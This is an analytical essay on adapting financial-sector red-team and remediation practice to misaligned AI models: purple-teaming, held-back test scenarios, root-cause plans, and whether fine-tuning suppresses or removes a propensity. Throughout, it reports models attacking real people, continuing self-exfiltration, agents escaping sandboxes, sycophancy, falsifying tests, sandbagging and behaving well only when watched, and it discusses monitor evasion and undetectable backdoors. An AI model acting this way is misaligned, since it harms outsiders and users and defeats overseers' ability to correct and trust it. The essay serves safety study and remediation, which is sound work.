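AISI gave Mythos 5 a standard summary of its actions so far, then either let it continue or asked it whether going ahead would be harmful. In some versions, AISI edited the summary to make clear that the target was a real person with no connection to the test. The Indian Express reported in *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* that the attack rate didn't fall. The model often agreed that the attack would do harm and then went ahead. In other cases it wrongly concluded that the target was simulated. Making sure the model knows when people are real therefore probably wouldn't be enough to fix the behavior.

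In a joint session, AISI's testers and Anthropic's training and monitoring staff would choose the next variations. They might try these four, using a simulated maintainer so that nobody outside gets hurt.

| Change to the scenario | What the teams could learn |
| --- | --- |
| Make the original task solvable by permitted means | Whether the model attacks outsiders only when it is stuck |
| Add an explicit rule against contacting anyone outside the test | Whether the model breaks a clear prohibition or only takes advantage of a missing one |
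| Replace the hacking task with an office task in which a reviewer keeps refusing to approve a report | Whether the model also deceives people outside cybersecurity |
| Turn on Anthropic's monitoring and block the first attempt | Whether the monitoring also catches the model's next route |

Anthropic has given some reason to try the last two. It said the underlying failures weren't necessarily specific to cyber incidents, and that its internal systems would have flagged the behavior immediately. The monitoring test would be much like the ECB's re-exploration of a planned scenario. The teams could also discuss, without running anything, what would have happened if the maintainer had approved the code.

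The testers and the training staff each know things the other group doesn't. The testers know which scenarios nearly produced the behavior, which reports seldom include. The training staff can check whether the model was ever rewarded for finding a way around a refusal. If it was, that would suggest a cause and further scenarios that the testers had no reason to think of.

To test a suspected cause, the teams would need fresh runs of each version. If they notice in 200 transcripts that the model attacks more often after three failures, counting those same transcripts as evidence for the pattern is circular. In *Propensity Inference*, Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues took explicit precautions against circular analysis when they measured how 12 features of a model's environment affect unsanctioned behavior.

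The bank's defenders attend their session and learn from what they hear. In this kind of session, the developer's staff would learn too, but the model wouldn't unless the developer then changed its instructions or trained it on what came up.

### Sharing scenarios or keeping them as tests

That training creates the main difficulty with purple-teaming a misalignment finding. The argument has three premises:

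1. The developer's staff learn most when the testers disclose every scenario in full.
2. The developer can train the model on any scenario it has seen.
3. Once the model has trained on a scenario, good behavior in that scenario is no longer a useful test of the fix.

If all three hold, the sessions that teach the developer most leave the testers with nothing to check the repair.

In its guidance, the ECB relies on something like the first premise, since it expects the testers to explain their tactics and objectives thoroughly. A developer who hears only that "the model deceives people when it is stuck" can't tell what the model had tried before, which messages it sent, or what monitoring missed. Going through more scenarios probably has diminishing returns, though, and a thirtieth one in which a model invents a colleague to win an argument won't teach anyone much.

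Developers already do what the second premise describes. *GPT-Red* (2026) reports that OpenAI has used automated red-teaming models in training each of its production models since GPT-5.2, and presents a successor to those red-teaming models. A promise not to train on the disclosed scenarios would help only partly, because a developer could still choose a fix to suit them. For example, it could prepare six candidate fixes, try each on the scenarios, and keep the one that does best.

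The third premise is too strong. If a model still misbehaves in a scenario it has trained on, the fix has failed, so a disclosed scenario remains useful for catching bad repairs. A good result is ambiguous. *Persona-Conditioned Adversarial Prompting* (2026) reports both kinds of result. It fine-tuned three models on attacks from an automated tool, then ran the tool again on the repaired models. For the Llama model, the attacks' success rate fell by at most 3 percentage points, so the repair clearly left most of the problem in place, although the tool needed two to four times as many attempts. For the Qwen model, the rate fell by 17 to 83 points, which is progress against this tool, but rerunning it can't show how the model would do against a different one.

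Oak shows the risk of reading too much into such progress. Training it on a general reasoning task raised its score on that task by 7 points but didn't improve its hacking score, where it was sandbagging. Training Cedar on one set of science questions, by contrast, also raised its scores on hacking challenges and tic-tac-toe. Someone who looked only at the task used for training would have seen both models improve and couldn't have told which one still underperformed elsewhere. Fine-tuning on cases that resemble a test often has this weakness.

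Banks have a milder version of the problem. A blue team could write a detection rule that catches only the exact tool the testers used and misses similar ones. But an engineer can inspect the rule and see how narrow it is, and the next full test starts from new threat intelligence.

#### Holding some scenarios back

Machine learning researchers usually keep some of their data for testing only. In purple-teaming, the testers could do the same by dividing their scenarios into two sets before the session. They would discuss the first set openly and keep the second from everyone who works on the fix. The split comes first because people can't forget what they have heard. Ideally, the people who run the session wouldn't know what is in the second set, since a tester who knows may give some of it away just by asking a pointed question.

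Dividing the scenarios at random probably wouldn't work well. Suppose the testers have 40 scenarios, and in 25 of them the model uses invented colleagues to pressure a reviewer. If they hold back ten at random, about six will closely resemble scenarios the developer has seen. The experiments of He and colleagues suggest that rewording an attack doesn't make it a new kind of attack. The testers would do better to hold back whole groups, such as every scenario in which the model misuses someone's credentials, as long as the groups still concern the same finding. If the fix works on a kind of deception the developer never saw, it has at least generalized a little.

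Withholding scenarios from the developer can weaken the repair, because a good repair needs the same variety as a good test. A developer who never sees the credential scenarios may train a narrower fix than it otherwise would have. The testers can reduce this risk by describing the suspected cause in general terms and withholding only the particular cases. The developer might then invent a credential scenario itself, which is fine if it is trying to cover the whole problem, but less so if it is guessing at the test.

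Withholding a scenario from the developer may also be hard to justify. If a held-back scenario shows that the model steals passwords in ordinary office work, and customers already use the model for such work, the testers should tell the developer immediately, even though they can no longer use that scenario as a held-back test. Passing a small held-back set, like a handful of clean reruns, is only weak evidence that the behavior has gone.

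A held-back scenario also has to be treated as disclosed once the model fails it in a retest, because the developer will need the transcript to understand why. Someone therefore has to keep writing new scenarios, and that person shouldn't be working on the fix. An outside evaluator is the obvious candidate, but may not have enough access to do the job well. In AISI's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection*, the methods that showed most promise needed deeper access to the model than outside evaluators often get. A separate internal team would have the access, but it would report to the same managers as the people whose fix it was testing.

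## Remediation and the remediation plan

By the time a bank starts on its remediation plan, the testers and the blue team have usually agreed on what happened and discussed possible fixes. The control team then drafts the plan, which lists every finding and what the bank will do about it.

### What a bank's plan must contain

Article 13 of *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025) lists what the plan must include for each finding. The ECB's *TIBER-EU Remediation Plan Guidance* (2025) gives the same list and some advice on drafting. The right-hand column of this table applies the list to an invented finding.

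| Required element | Example |
| --- | --- |
| The shortcoming | A payments server lacked a seven-month-old security update, and the testers used the gap to take control of it |
| The measures, with their priority and expected completion | Install the update (urgent, by Friday) and add the server to the update schedule (high, within a month) |
| A root cause analysis | The server was missing from the bank's inventory, so nobody scheduled its updates |
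| The staff or functions responsible | Head of infrastructure |
| The risk of not acting | An intruder could alter payments |
| The risk of the measure itself, where relevant | The update could interrupt payments, so staff will install it at the weekend |

Where relevant, the measures must also improve the bank's ability to detect and respond to an attack. If the blue team missed the intruder on the payments server, installing the update isn't enough, because the next intruder may get in another way and also go unnoticed.

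The ECB also wants the plan to have one manager responsible for all of it, a separate owner for each finding, and deadlines based on each finding's severity. The bank can choose the format.

### Repairing the process as well as the system

The ECB expects a bank to deal with each finding at two levels. The bank must patch the system that the testers found unpatched and, as needed, strengthen its patching process so that staff routinely patch systems across the whole organisation. The testers saw only the machines along their route, and if one of those had missed seven months of updates, others probably had too.

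STAR-FS is a sister scheme to CBEST for a wider range of firms. In a worked example in the Bank of England's *STAR-FS Remediation Plan Template* (2024), a badly configured template for digital certificates lets an ordinary user steal credentials and gain higher privileges. The firm had deployed the certificate template to a vendor's standard without testing it.

Removing the faulty template lowers the risk only from critical to high. The firm then looks for similar systems across its group, stops setting up new ones, and writes a rule to detect the attack, which lowers the risk to medium. The risk becomes low only after the firm reworks how it designs and assesses certificates. These ratings are illustrative, but they show that the Bank expects the obvious repair to remove little of the risk.

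The Bank of England's *2025 CBEST Thematic*, which draws on 13 assessments, warns that quick fixes often leave underlying weaknesses in place. It says that poor asset management, weak identity controls and inadequate oversight of suppliers often lead to recurring vulnerabilities. The Bank doesn't count how many repairs failed this way, so the warning is a supervisor's judgement. The report suggests that firms set milestones for reducing risk as well as for completing technical tasks. For example, a firm could install an update on 400 machines and still be at risk because it missed the one that handles payments.

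### Leaving a finding open

Under the ECB's guidance, a bank can decide not to fix a finding immediately if the risk is within its risk appetite (the amount of risk it is willing to accept) or if the repair would cost far more than it is worth, but it must justify the decision. The STAR-FS template is stricter about follow-up and requires the firm's risk management function to assess the decision, which must have a due date and a plan for revisiting it if the business or the threats change.

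Anthropic made a similar decision about Claude Opus 4, which it released in May 2025. In tests, once the model believed it had already begun copying its own weights off Anthropic's servers, it generally continued. In the system card (a developer's report on a model's testing), Anthropic explains that ordinary training hadn't substantially penalized this behavior, and that it added targeted measures only very late. The behavior was therefore still largely present in the released model.

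Anthropic did not consider this an immediate threat because it believed its security was good enough to stop a model of that ability, and because its tests showed that models generally avoid starting such attempts. These are reasonable grounds, but neither necessarily holds for a more capable successor. A due date would force the developer to check them again.

### Measures for an AI model

Remediation means the measures a developer takes to deal with a model's misaligned behavior and its root cause. The developer can change the model's surroundings, its weights, or the training that produced the weights. The table lists the measures roughly from shallowest to deepest, although withdrawal doesn't fit this order well because it stops the behavior completely without repairing anything.

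| Measure | What it changes | What it leaves |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Limiting permissions or adding monitoring | What the model can reach, or how soon people notice what it does | The model's propensity, and any route that the limits and monitors don't cover |
| Changing the system prompt | The model's instructions in a particular product | The weights, so the behavior can return wherever the model runs without the new instructions |
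| Fine-tuning | The weights | The data or rewards that produced the behavior, and possibly the propensity itself |
| Returning to an earlier version | The whole model, including anything the newer version did better | Faults that the earlier version already had, and the cause of the new one |
| Correcting the data or reward and retraining | The suspected cause, and through it the next model | Models already in use or in training, and any cause the developer missed |
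| Withdrawal | Whether anyone can use the model | The training process, related models, and copies outside the developer's control |

#### Permissions and monitoring

Limits on access work quickly and don't depend on understanding the model, but a persistent model may find a way around them. Before the attack on Hugging Face, for example, OpenAI staff rebuilt the service that agents had been using as a message board and blocked the known route to administrator access. According to the timeline in OpenAI's technical report, the rebuilt service went online on 6 July, and by the end of 8 July agents had used it to reach the internet and had set up a new message board.

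OpenAI designed its later measures on the assumption that any single barrier can fail. It now requires high-risk code written by models to run inside isolated virtual machines, behind two independent layers of network controls.

OpenAI has also extended its monitoring of models' written reasoning to more of its research. The most severe alerts page staff at any hour, and staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have paged its security team more than a day before the breach. That estimate may partly reflect hindsight, because OpenAI used what it learned from the investigation to make its monitor better at catching this kind of behavior (*The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*, 2026).

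Monitoring can also fail when a model's faulty reasoning makes its actions look justified. AISI's *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026) cites an earlier incident analysis by Anthropic, in which Anthropic's offline monitor would probably not have flagged Mythos 5 for this reason. AISI responded to the GitHub attack by improving its evaluation security, sandboxing and monitoring. It doesn't train Mythos 5, so the deeper measures were up to Anthropic.

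#### The system prompt

A prompt change can suppress a behavior without removing the model's tendency toward it, as a harmless quirk in OpenAI's models shows. Beginning with GPT-5.1, the models mentioned goblins, gremlins and other creatures more and more often. GPT-5.5 was already in training by the time OpenAI found the cause. *Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, 2026) recounts that the company added an instruction against mentioning creatures to the prompt in Codex, its coding product. OpenAI also published a command that starts Codex without the instruction, for users who want the creature references back, which implies that the model still had the habit.

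#### Fine-tuning

Anthropic used fine-tuning to address odd behavior in an early version of Claude Opus 4. The model sometimes acted like the deceptive AI in one of Anthropic's published experiments, and mentioned a fictional chicken company from it. Anthropic believes this happened because the model's pretraining data included about 150,000 transcripts of the experiment without the system prompts that explained the fictional setting.

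Anthropic fine-tuned the model on the experiment's prompts, paired with responses based on the behavior of an older model that hadn't seen the transcripts. This largely eliminated the behavior, but Anthropic could no longer rely on evaluations related to that experiment for this model. It also began adding a machine-readable marker to the transcripts it publishes, so that they are easier to exclude from future models' training data. In the ECB's terms, the fine-tuning was a system patch and the marker was a process improvement.

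#### Earlier versions

Going back to an earlier version is quick and can work even if nobody knows what went wrong, but it requires an earlier version without the fault. The goblins built up over several generations of models, so OpenAI would have had to give up several generations of improvements to get rid of them this way.

#### Data and rewards

OpenAI eventually traced ChatGPT's mentions of goblins to a reward used in training. ChatGPT's optional "Nerdy" personality produced only 2.5% of its responses but two-thirds of its mentions of goblins. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked, the reward meant to encourage that personality tended to score answers with "goblin" or "gremlin" higher than other answers to the same problem.

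The habit also spread to answers given without the Nerdy prompt. OpenAI thinks the model's own outputs helped spread it, since later training reuses some of them as examples. Removing the reward alone would therefore have left goblins in the training data. OpenAI retired the personality, removed the reward, and filtered out examples that contained creature words, but these changes came too late for GPT-5.5.

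#### Withdrawal

After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI quarantined the research model behind most of the attack. But it had begun training other research models in the same two months, May and June, and quarantining one model doesn't repair any faults the others share. In August 2026 OpenAI was also keeping its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it used smaller runs to study the models' behavior and check its safeguards. A developer that has published a model's weights can't withdraw the copies other people have downloaded.

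### What can count as a root cause

A bank can usually trace an unpatched server back through a series of ordinary decisions. The causes of a model's behavior are harder to establish. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) sorts them into three groups, which can form a chain:

- *System factors* are choices in training, development and design that make an incident more likely.
- *Contextual factors* are the inputs and outside conditions that bring it about.
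- *Cognitive errors* are flaws in how the agent observes, understands, decides or acts.

For the coding agent that edited a faulty test, a reward for passing tests by any means would be a system factor. The test itself, which was impossible to pass, is a contextual factor. If the agent also misread its instructions as permission to change the test, that misreading is a cognitive error.

The framework treats these as hypotheses and matches them to the evidence needed to test them, such as activity logs, system documentation and information about the agent's tools. Much of the evidence about training is available only to the developer.

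#### The dataset missing from Claude Opus 4's training

Early versions of Claude Opus 4 followed harmful instructions in system prompts much too readily. In simulated tests, they tried to buy stolen identities and weapons-grade nuclear material, and advised on terrorist attacks. When Anthropic gave them prompts for a medical app that sold sham products, they almost always complied.

While investigating, Anthropic found that it had accidentally left out the only fine-tuning dataset that contained harmful system prompts. This is about as close as a model gets to an unpatched server, since something specific was missing and staff could put it back. But Anthropic didn't think the omission was the only cause, and it had to make several other kinds of changes to its fine-tuning besides restoring the dataset. The final model took the actions under investigation very rarely, generally only when someone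 had also written much of its response for it.

Because Anthropic made several changes, the improvement doesn't show how much the missing dataset mattered. Restoring it wouldn't stop someone from leaving out another. A bank's plan would need to explain how the mistake went unnoticed and add a check that compares the datasets used in a training run with the intended list.

#### The sycophantic GPT-4o update

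On Friday 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o that made the model noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the system prompt to reduce the harm. On Monday, it began restoring the previous version, a process that took about 24 hours.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives an early assessment of the cause. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when OpenAI tested them separately. One was a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favor agreeable answers. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. If so, no single change was faulty, and a root cause analysis limited to finding one would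 have missed the problem.

The rollback doesn't confirm this explanation, because it removed every change at once and would have worked equally well if the cause had been something else in the update. OpenAI could test the explanation by training versions that each leave out one change and comparing how sycophantic they are.

OpenAI's explanation of why it released the update is better supported than its explanation of the training. It had no deployment evaluation for sycophancy. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but the other evaluations generally looked good and trial users seemed to like the model, so OpenAI released it. It later promised to add sycophancy evaluations and to let such problems block a launch, even when the evidence is only qualitative. These changes make sense whichever explanation of the training is right, which is a good reason to include the release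 process in a root cause analysis.

### A plan for an invented finding

The invented case of the coding agent that edited a faulty test can also illustrate a complete plan. Suppose the developer has since looked through the model's training tasks and found many others with faulty tests. The first table covers the finding as a whole.

| Element | Entry |
| --- | --- |
| Owner of the plan | Vice-president for engineering |
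| Shortcoming | The agent falsified the test in 24 of 200 reruns of the original task, and in 1 of 200 once staff had corrected the test. Monitoring logged the edit in the original run but raised no alert. |
| Probable root cause in training | About 1,200 of 40,000 coding tasks had tests that no correct program could pass. The grader checked only whether the tests passed, so it rewarded the model for altering them. |
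| Probable root cause in the process | Nobody checked that new tasks were solvable before using them in training. |
| Risk of not acting | Customers release faulty software because they believe it passed its tests, and later models learn the same behavior. |
| Risk accepted for now | The current model stays in use until a fine-tuned version is ready, because it will no longer be able to edit tests. The plan's owner reviews this on 30 April, or immediately if the agent falsifies results in another way. |

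The second table lists the measures.

| Measure and priority | Responsible | Due | Risk of the measure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Make test files read-only unless a user approves a change (urgent) | Head of product engineering | 2 March | Users may approve changes without reading them, and the agent may cheat in some other way |
| Tell the agent in the system prompt to stop and report a test that seems impossible (urgent) | Head of product engineering | 4 March | The agent may give up on tasks that are hard but possible |
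| Rerun the original tests on a separate machine and raise an alert if the results differ from the agent's report (high) | Head of monitoring | 20 March | Frequent false alarms may lead staff to ignore real ones |
| Fine-tune the model on examples of honest reports about faulty tests, and penalize falsified ones (high) | Head of training | 30 April | Penalizing visible signs of misbehavior can teach a model to hide them |
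| Require a working solution for every new coding task before it enters training (high) | Head of training data | 31 May | Useful tasks may be lost because nobody can solve them yet |
| Repair or remove the faulty tasks, reward correct reports that a task is impossible, and train the next model on the result (medium) | Head of training | 30 September | The next model may call tasks impossible to avoid work, or develop a new fault |

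The read-only files come first because staff can set them up in a day and know what they will do. They don't make the agent any more honest. The agent could still write a program that recognises the test's input and returns the expected answer without doing the calculation. That would also get past the alert, because the original test would pass. To catch it, staff would need extra tests that the agent hasn't seen.

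The invented plan's reward for reporting impossible tasks resembles a measure OpenAI took after the Hugging Face incident, when it began expanding its use of graders that reward a model for identifying broken tasks, asking for clarification or stopping safely. In the invented plan, the grader must also check that the task really is impossible. Otherwise the developer would still be rewarding false reports, because the model could claim that a solvable task is impossible.

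The root causes are only probable, so the developer should test them before it spends months on retraining. It could train two small models, one on all 40,000 tasks and one without the 1,200 faulty tasks, and give both the same impossible tasks. If both cheat equally often, the faulty tasks probably aren't the main cause, and the developer should look for another explanation. If the model trained without the faulty tasks cheats less, that would support the diagnosis but not prove it, because large models may behave differently from small ones.

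The STAR-FS template also requires firms to consider whether a similar problem exists elsewhere in the organisation. Here the developer would check its other agents and other kinds of task in which a model reports on its own work. A model that learned to falsify software tests might also falsify the results of a data analysis.

A bank can usually be fairly sure what a repair will do before making it, but an AI developer is less sure what fine-tuning or retraining will do, so its remediation plan may have to change after the retest. Under STAR-FS, a firm should agree any change to the plan's actions, deadlines or owners with the regulator. An AI developer generally has no equivalent authority to agree changes with.

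OpenAI's published plan after the Hugging Face incident is the closest real counterpart. It explains how training may have encouraged the behavior and sets out measures for security, monitoring, training and incident response. However, it doesn't give each measure an owner and a completion date, as Article 13 would require, though OpenAI may have these in an internal version. OpenAI's own Safety Advisory Group, made up of its safety leaders, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board reviewed the work.

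## Suppression and removal of a propensity

After a developer fine-tunes a model on better conduct, the misaligned behavior may stop appearing in tests. The fix is *suppression* if the behavior stops in the tested situations but can still appear in others or return. It is *removal* if the propensity is gone in all relevant situations and doesn't return easily. It helps to specify which situations are relevant and what counts as returning easily.

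### Four grades of fix

Let *p*(*w*, *s*) be the probability that a model with weights *w* misbehaves in situation *s*. The situation includes everything the model has to work with, such as its system prompt, tools and files. For the invented coding agent, *p* was about 0.12 with the impossible test and about 0.005 after staff corrected the test. The agent's propensity to falsify tests is the full set of these probabilities across situations.

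Fine-tuning replaces *w* with new weights *w′*. Let *T* be the situations the testers tried, *U* the situations the developer expects in use, and ε a small limit the developer will accept, such as 1 in 10,000.

| Grade | What a fix at this grade achieves | Condition |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Tested prompts | The model rarely misbehaves in the situations the testers tried | *p*(*w′*, *s*) ≤ ε for every *s* in *T* |
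| 2. Expected use | It rarely misbehaves in any situation expected in use | *p*(*w′*, *s*) ≤ ε for every *s* in *U* |
| 3. Durability | This stays true after ordinary further training, which turns *w′* into *w″* | *p*(*w″*, *s*) ≤ ε for every *s* in *U* and every *w″* that such training could produce |
| 4. Mechanism | The internal process that produced the behavior no longer does so | None in terms of *p* alone, since two models can behave identically and work differently inside |

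A fix suppresses a propensity if it stops the behavior on the tested prompts but doesn't work across expected use or doesn't last. Removal requires the fix to work across expected use and to last. It doesn't strictly require a change in the mechanism behind the behavior, although such a change would be a good reason to expect the fix to last.

The limit applies to each situation separately because an average can hide a serious problem. Suppose one request in 10,000 contains a cue that always makes the model misbehave. The average rate is 1 in 10,000, which looks acceptable, but a product with 5 million requests a day would misbehave 500 times a day. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) makes a related criticism of single summary rates, that they depend on the benchmark's mix of situations.

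Their alternative places a model on a scale, such as risk aversion, and gives each task a range on that scale where a model is likely to succeed. For example, given a choice between a certain $10, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500, a reckless model takes the 1% chance and an overcautious one takes the $10. Both miss the 50% chance of $30, which has the highest expected value. A model's position should carry over to new tasks, and in their experiments it helped predict behavior on held-out tasks. But a single position can't describe a model that misbehaves only when a prompt mentions fish.

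#### How the grades come apart

Some models show *conditional misalignment*, misaligned behavior that appears only when the prompt contains certain cues. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on a mixture of harmless recipes and poisonous fish recipes, and some then gave misaligned answers only when a question involved fishing or the sea. A fix can likewise work on the tested prompts but fail in expected use.

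A fix can also work throughout expected use without being durable. Many different sets of weights produce the same good behavior, and some of them need very little further training to produce the bad behavior again. This return of a suppressed behavior after further training is called *reactivation*. *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably* (He, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) measures durability separately because a low rate of misbehavior straight after a fix doesn't guarantee that the fix will last.

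A fix can also last without changing the mechanism behind the behavior. Suppose the coding agent still works out which edit would make the faulty test pass, but a later step in its computation blocks the edit. If ordinary training never weakens that step, the behavior stays suppressed even though the process that produced it is intact. A prompt the developer didn't anticipate might still get past the block.

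Some of the stronger grades imply weaker ones. A durable fix also works in expected use, since the cases it covers include the one with no further training. A fix that works in expected use also works on the tested prompts, as long as the testers tried only situations the developer expects. A change in the mechanism guarantees none of the other three, because the agent may have learned to edit tests in two different ways, and disabling one would leave the other.

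Researchers use a similar scale for *unlearning*, the attempt to make a trained model lose particular knowledge. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (Shankar, Bhardwaj et al., 2026) distinguishes suppressing knowledge in a model's outputs, weakening the model's internal representation of it, and true forgetting, which makes the model equivalent to one retrained without the relevant data. None of the methods the paper reviews achieves true forgetting.

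That standard is hard to apply to a propensity. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) points out that retraining can leave out particular pieces of data but can't target a general pattern the model learned from many of them. A habit of falsifying results is such a pattern, and if it came from a reward, there may be no obvious set of examples to leave out.

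### Software patches and weight updates

Suppose a payment program accepts negative amounts, so a customer can "pay" minus €500 and receive money. An engineer adds a line that rejects any amount below zero. A reviewer can read the line, check that every payment passes through it, and conclude that no negative payment will succeed, including amounts nobody has tested. Tests alone wouldn't support that conclusion. The fix also lasts until someone changes the program, and the version history normally records any change.

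Fine-tuning can slightly change billions of a model's parameters, and no single parameter corresponds to a behavior such as editing the test. A developer can list every change and still not know what the model will do in an untested situation. Bogen and colleagues make the same point about deleting information. Unlike a database, a model's parameters have no entry to find and erase, and they aren't easy to interpret. Later training usually changes many of the same parameters again.

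Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) argue in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* that two datasets with no examples in common can lead to the same weights. The weights alone therefore can't prove that a model has unlearned an example, so a company has to provide evidence of the procedure it used.

Software patches can also fail, either because they block the reported attack but miss a variant or because a later edit brings the old bug back. In December 2021, the first fix for Log4Shell, a serious flaw in a widely used logging library, turned out to be incomplete in some configurations, and the library's maintainers released another within days. Large programs also interact in ways that no reviewer fully understands. Fine-tuning therefore differs from patching only in degree, but the difference is large. An engineer can usually find out why a patch missed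 a variant by reading the code, while a developer whose fine-tuning missed one has another transcript of misbehavior and often no explanation.

### Hard cases

A propensity is much like what philosophers call a *disposition*, such as the fragility of a glass, and they have long disputed what it takes to have one. On the simplest account, a glass is fragile if it would break when struck. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) describes several counterexamples. A glass in protective packing wouldn't break when struck, but most people would still call it fragile, so the packing seems to *mask* the disposition. Another counterexample is a live electrical wire attached to a device that makes it dead whenever something is about to touch it. The wire is live, but nobody can show this by touching it. Philosophers call the device a *fink*.

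David Manley and Ryan Wasserman respond that a glass is fragile if it would break in a suitable proportion of the cases in which something strikes it. This is close to treating a propensity as a pattern of probabilities, and it has a similar difficulty, because someone has to decide which cases to include and how much each one counts.

#### A model that stays honest only when watched

This model resembles the wire with the fink, except that its weights don't have to change when a test begins. Being watched is part of the situation, so *p* is low when the model is watched and high otherwise, and a fix that works on the tested prompts fails in expected use.

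Some philosophers would deny that the packed glass is disposed to break when struck. They would say only that it is disposed to break when struck without its packing. A developer can describe the watched model either way, because the probabilities are the same under both descriptions. In practice, however, testers cannot observe the unwatched behavior of a model that recognizes every test.

#### A model that relearns from ten examples

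Suppose a repaired model never misbehaves in use, but training it on ten examples of the old behavior is enough to bring that behavior back. If those examples could easily turn up in an ordinary dataset, the fix isn't durable and the developer has only suppressed the behavior. If they would be used only by someone who wanted the behavior back, the fix may be durable in the sense defined here. It would still be a poor fix for a model whose weights are public, because anyone could train it on those examples.

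The number ten is also hard to interpret without knowing how many examples a similar model that had never misbehaved would need to learn the behavior. If that model would also need ten, the repaired model learns the behavior no more easily. If it would need a thousand, the repaired model probably retains some of the old propensity.

#### A model that represents the bad option and rejects it

A coding agent that reports a faulty test may well have recognized that it could edit the test instead. Recognizing an option isn't the same as having a propensity to take it, and a model may need to recognize misconduct to avoid it. Bogen and colleagues describe something similar in copyright, where a filter that blocks pictures of Spiderman has to contain enough information about Spiderman to identify them. A developer who tried to remove all of a model's knowledge of the bad option might make the model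 worse at refusing it.

It is less clear whether the model still has the propensity if one part of it pushes toward the edit and another part blocks it. Such a model is like a glass with the packing built in. The philosopher Sungho Choi holds that a glass isn't fragile if something intrinsic to it would stop it from breaking, but several others disagree. On Choi's view, a model whose own weights reliably block the behavior doesn't have the propensity, while on the opposing view the propensity is present but masked. The developer doesn't need to settle this, but does need to know whether later training or an unusual prompt could weaken the block while leaving the push toward the edit in place.

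#### A person who has mastered a bad temper

Suppose a woman used to shout at colleagues but hasn't done so for twenty years, even through two redundancies and a divorce. She still feels the anger but lets it pass. The mechanism behind her shouting hasn't entirely changed, but the fix works in everyday life and has lasted. Most people would rightly trust her, so trust doesn't always require a change in the mechanism.

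However, her colleagues have better evidence than an AI developer usually has. They have seen her under real strain, often when she had no reason to think anyone was judging her, and nobody can alter her character overnight. A developer may retrain a model after only a few months of use, and the model's good record may not apply to the new version.

### The argument that nobody can know

The case against relying on fine-tuning for removal has five premises and a conclusion:

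1. A fix removes a propensity only if the model rarely misbehaves in any situation expected in use, and this stays true after ordinary further training.
2. A developer could learn this only from the model's weights, from its behavior, or from the method used to make the fix.
3. Nobody can yet read a propensity off the weights.
4. Tests cover only some situations, and a model can behave well in all of those and badly in others.
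5. Fine-tuning changes the model's outputs on the training examples and guarantees nothing about other situations or later training.
6. Therefore, nobody can know that fine-tuning has removed a propensity.

If "know" means "be certain", the argument works, but it also implies that engineers can't know a bridge is safe, because they can't test it under every possible load. People still reasonably rely on bridges. The argument is more interesting if "know" means "have strong evidence", and then its third, fourth and fifth premises need a closer look.

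#### Weights and tests

The worst case for inspection and testing comes from cryptography. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that a malicious trainer can give a model a *backdoor*, a hidden way to change its output by slightly altering the input. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient tester without the secret key can find even one input on which the backdoored model differs from the original. For some simple types of model, even someone with the weights and the training data can't detect the backdoor. Some of these backdoors can survive further training.

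But that proof applies only if a trainer tampers with the model directly or with the random numbers used in training. Most misaligned behavior presumably arises without such a trainer. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers triggers that a model learns only from the labels on its training examples. A training procedure that can teach a model to recognize a trigger this way is itself a way to learn the trigger, so it cannot install one that is too hard to learn. Anyone with the model's weights and as many labeled examples as the attacker used can therefore reconstruct the trigger.

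This makes the third and fourth premises less absolute, since ordinary training probably can't hide a behavior as securely as cryptography can, but it doesn't make them false in practice. The labeled examples must include both prompts that trigger the behavior and prompts that don't, and a developer who doesn't know the trigger may have no prompts that set it off. Kaneko acknowledges that access to the weights doesn't supply such prompts.

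#### The method used to make the fix

A method can sometimes provide a guarantee that no inspection could. In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) show that, for certain mathematical tasks, one can remove a backdoor without finding it. They compare this to washing one's hands, which removes germs whether or not anyone has seen them.

The simplest example is a program that adds numbers in a fixed range that wraps around like a clock, but gives wrong answers on a random 15% of inputs. To add *x* and *y*, the user picks a random number *u* and has the program calculate *x* + *u* and *y* − *u*, then add the two results. The *u* cancels out, so the answer should still be *x* + *y*. Each attempt uses the program three times, so it goes wrong at most about 45% of the time. Because that is less than half, the most common answer over many attempts is almost certainly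 right, even if the program always gets *x* + *y* wrong when asked directly.

So even if nobody can detect it, someone may still be able to know it has gone. But this method depends on the structure of addition, which lets the user replace one question with several random ones. Nobody has found a comparable structure in a task such as writing an honest report, and the method isn't fine-tuning. The fifth premise therefore still stands, and is probably the strongest of the five. After fine-tuning, strong evidence of a good fix can come only from what testers later observe.

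### Is removal the right standard?

A developer can train almost any behavior into almost any capable model. If removal meant that no training could ever bring the behavior back, no model would qualify, including one that had never misbehaved. Durability here therefore means lasting through ordinary training, and a behavior counts as removed if it doesn't return easily.

To measure how easily an unwanted ability returns, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, compare how fast a repaired model and a model that never had the ability learn it. Even a repaired model trained to match the other model's outputs almost perfectly relearned the ability much faster. A new network with random starting weights, trained on the same outputs, learned it at about the same speed as the model that never had it.

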